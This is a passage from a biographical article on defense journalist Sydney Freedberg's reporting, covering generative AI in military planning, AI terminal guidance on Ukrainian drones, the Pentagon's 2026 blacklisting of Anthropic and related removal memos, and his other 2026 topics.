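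Freedberg probably also wrote Breaking Defense's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023), which reuses a quotation from the Groen interview. Analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent research group, thought generative AI could summarize intelligence, find the right database among hundreds, and eventually direct other software to organize supply convoys. They opposed letting it send orders to armed drones and wanted a trained person to check every plan. They said checking a draft takes much less time than writing one. This answers the objection that human review is slow, but not Scharre's point that reviewers stop paying attention.

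The analysts said their proposals complied with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The site covered the directive's revision in early 2023, though it is unclear whether Freedberg wrote the article. Scharre told Breaking Defense (2023) that the old version had required a review of certain weapons without explaining how to get one. Mary Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, objected that the new version did nothing to curb proliferation. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

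### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Freedberg reported on a study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, and interviewed her for *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (Breaking Defense, 2025). The drones had limited autonomy. A person selected the target, and software then flew the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 meters, so it could still hit if jamming cut the control signal or the pilot's hands shook. Bondar put the success rate at 70 to 80 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones under manual control.

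Ukrainian developers kept the cost down by starting with free AI models, which they retrained on the military's battlefield data, often for a particular type of drone or part of the front. Companies had to do the training on government computers and could take away only the finished software. They encrypted it before installing it on drones, in case the Russians captured one. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, but only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance. Bondar estimated that the military wanted it on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

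Freedberg then drew a conclusion that these figures don't support. He wrote that a million AI-assisted drones, each three or four times as likely to hit, would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power." But if half of 2 million drones become four times as accurate and the other half stay the same, there are only two and a half times as many hits. Even on the most generous reading of Bondar's rates, an improvement from 10 to 80 percent, there would be four and a half times as many.

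The Royal Australian Air Force listed the article on its professional education site, with a summary that repeated the success rates but not the twelvefold claim. Unlike CNAS, the air force had no expert of its own to promote, so its choice is better evidence that military readers found the article useful. But the site lists more than 2,000 articles, so being included is a modest distinction.

Bondar told Freedberg, "We're very far from killer robots." Small Wars Journal (August 2026) described a reported Ukrainian test in which drones were allowed to select and strike targets without human oversight. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, made the claim, which the government had not confirmed.

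### The Anthropic memos

Freedberg's clearest original disclosure in these years came from a dispute over limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its products.

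In July, Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* described a July 9 memo, obtained by the site, in which the Air Force Research Laboratory asked contractors to report by August 1 any use of Anthropic products and to remove them by September 1. Neither deadline had been reported before. The laboratory wanted time for paperwork before the department-wide deadline of September 29. The article's summary line appears in Freedberg's author archive, which supports attributing the article to him, and his colleagues Mark Pomerleau and Theresa Hitchens contributed to it.

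That second date came from another memo the site had obtained. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had ordered the removal of Anthropic products within 180 days, or by September 2, as CBS reported. On April 2 she issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days. Freedberg also confirmed the new date on an official website where contractors reported their compliance.

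The April memo also no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk." Freedberg noted the change but did not explain it, and the Pentagon did not respond to requests for comment. Despite the omission, the government continued to defend the designation in court.

The dates on the memos also indicated that the order had moved slowly through the military. The Air Force did not issue its version, less than a page long, until May 21. Contractors had a harder job because software companies often build on one another's products, so a customer may not know which programs depend on Anthropic.

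A California judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on August 27 but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on September 25, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Two weeks before that ruling, a senior Pentagon official told reporters that the transition on classified systems was about 90 percent complete, according to Vincent.

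### Other subjects in 2026

By September 2026 Freedberg's beat looked very different from how it had in 2021. Of 14 recent entries in his Breaking Defense archive, seven concern AI, drones or cyber. Besides the Anthropic report, they cover a program to buy thousands of cheap drones for use in the Pacific, a new drone-buying office, a drone company's planned AI command system, and a campaign to recruit AI specialists. The two on cyber cover the Army's search for weak points in its networks and security rules that Pentagon officials considered too burdensome for contractors.

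The remaining subjects include 3D printing for repairs in the Pacific and miniature power cells that could last for decades without recharging. The newest of the 14 articles is about the difficulty of building a military network, which was also the subject of his 2008 reporting from Fort Bliss. The director of the Space Development Agency admitted, "We should be there already," after the agency missed its own deadline for a network in orbit.
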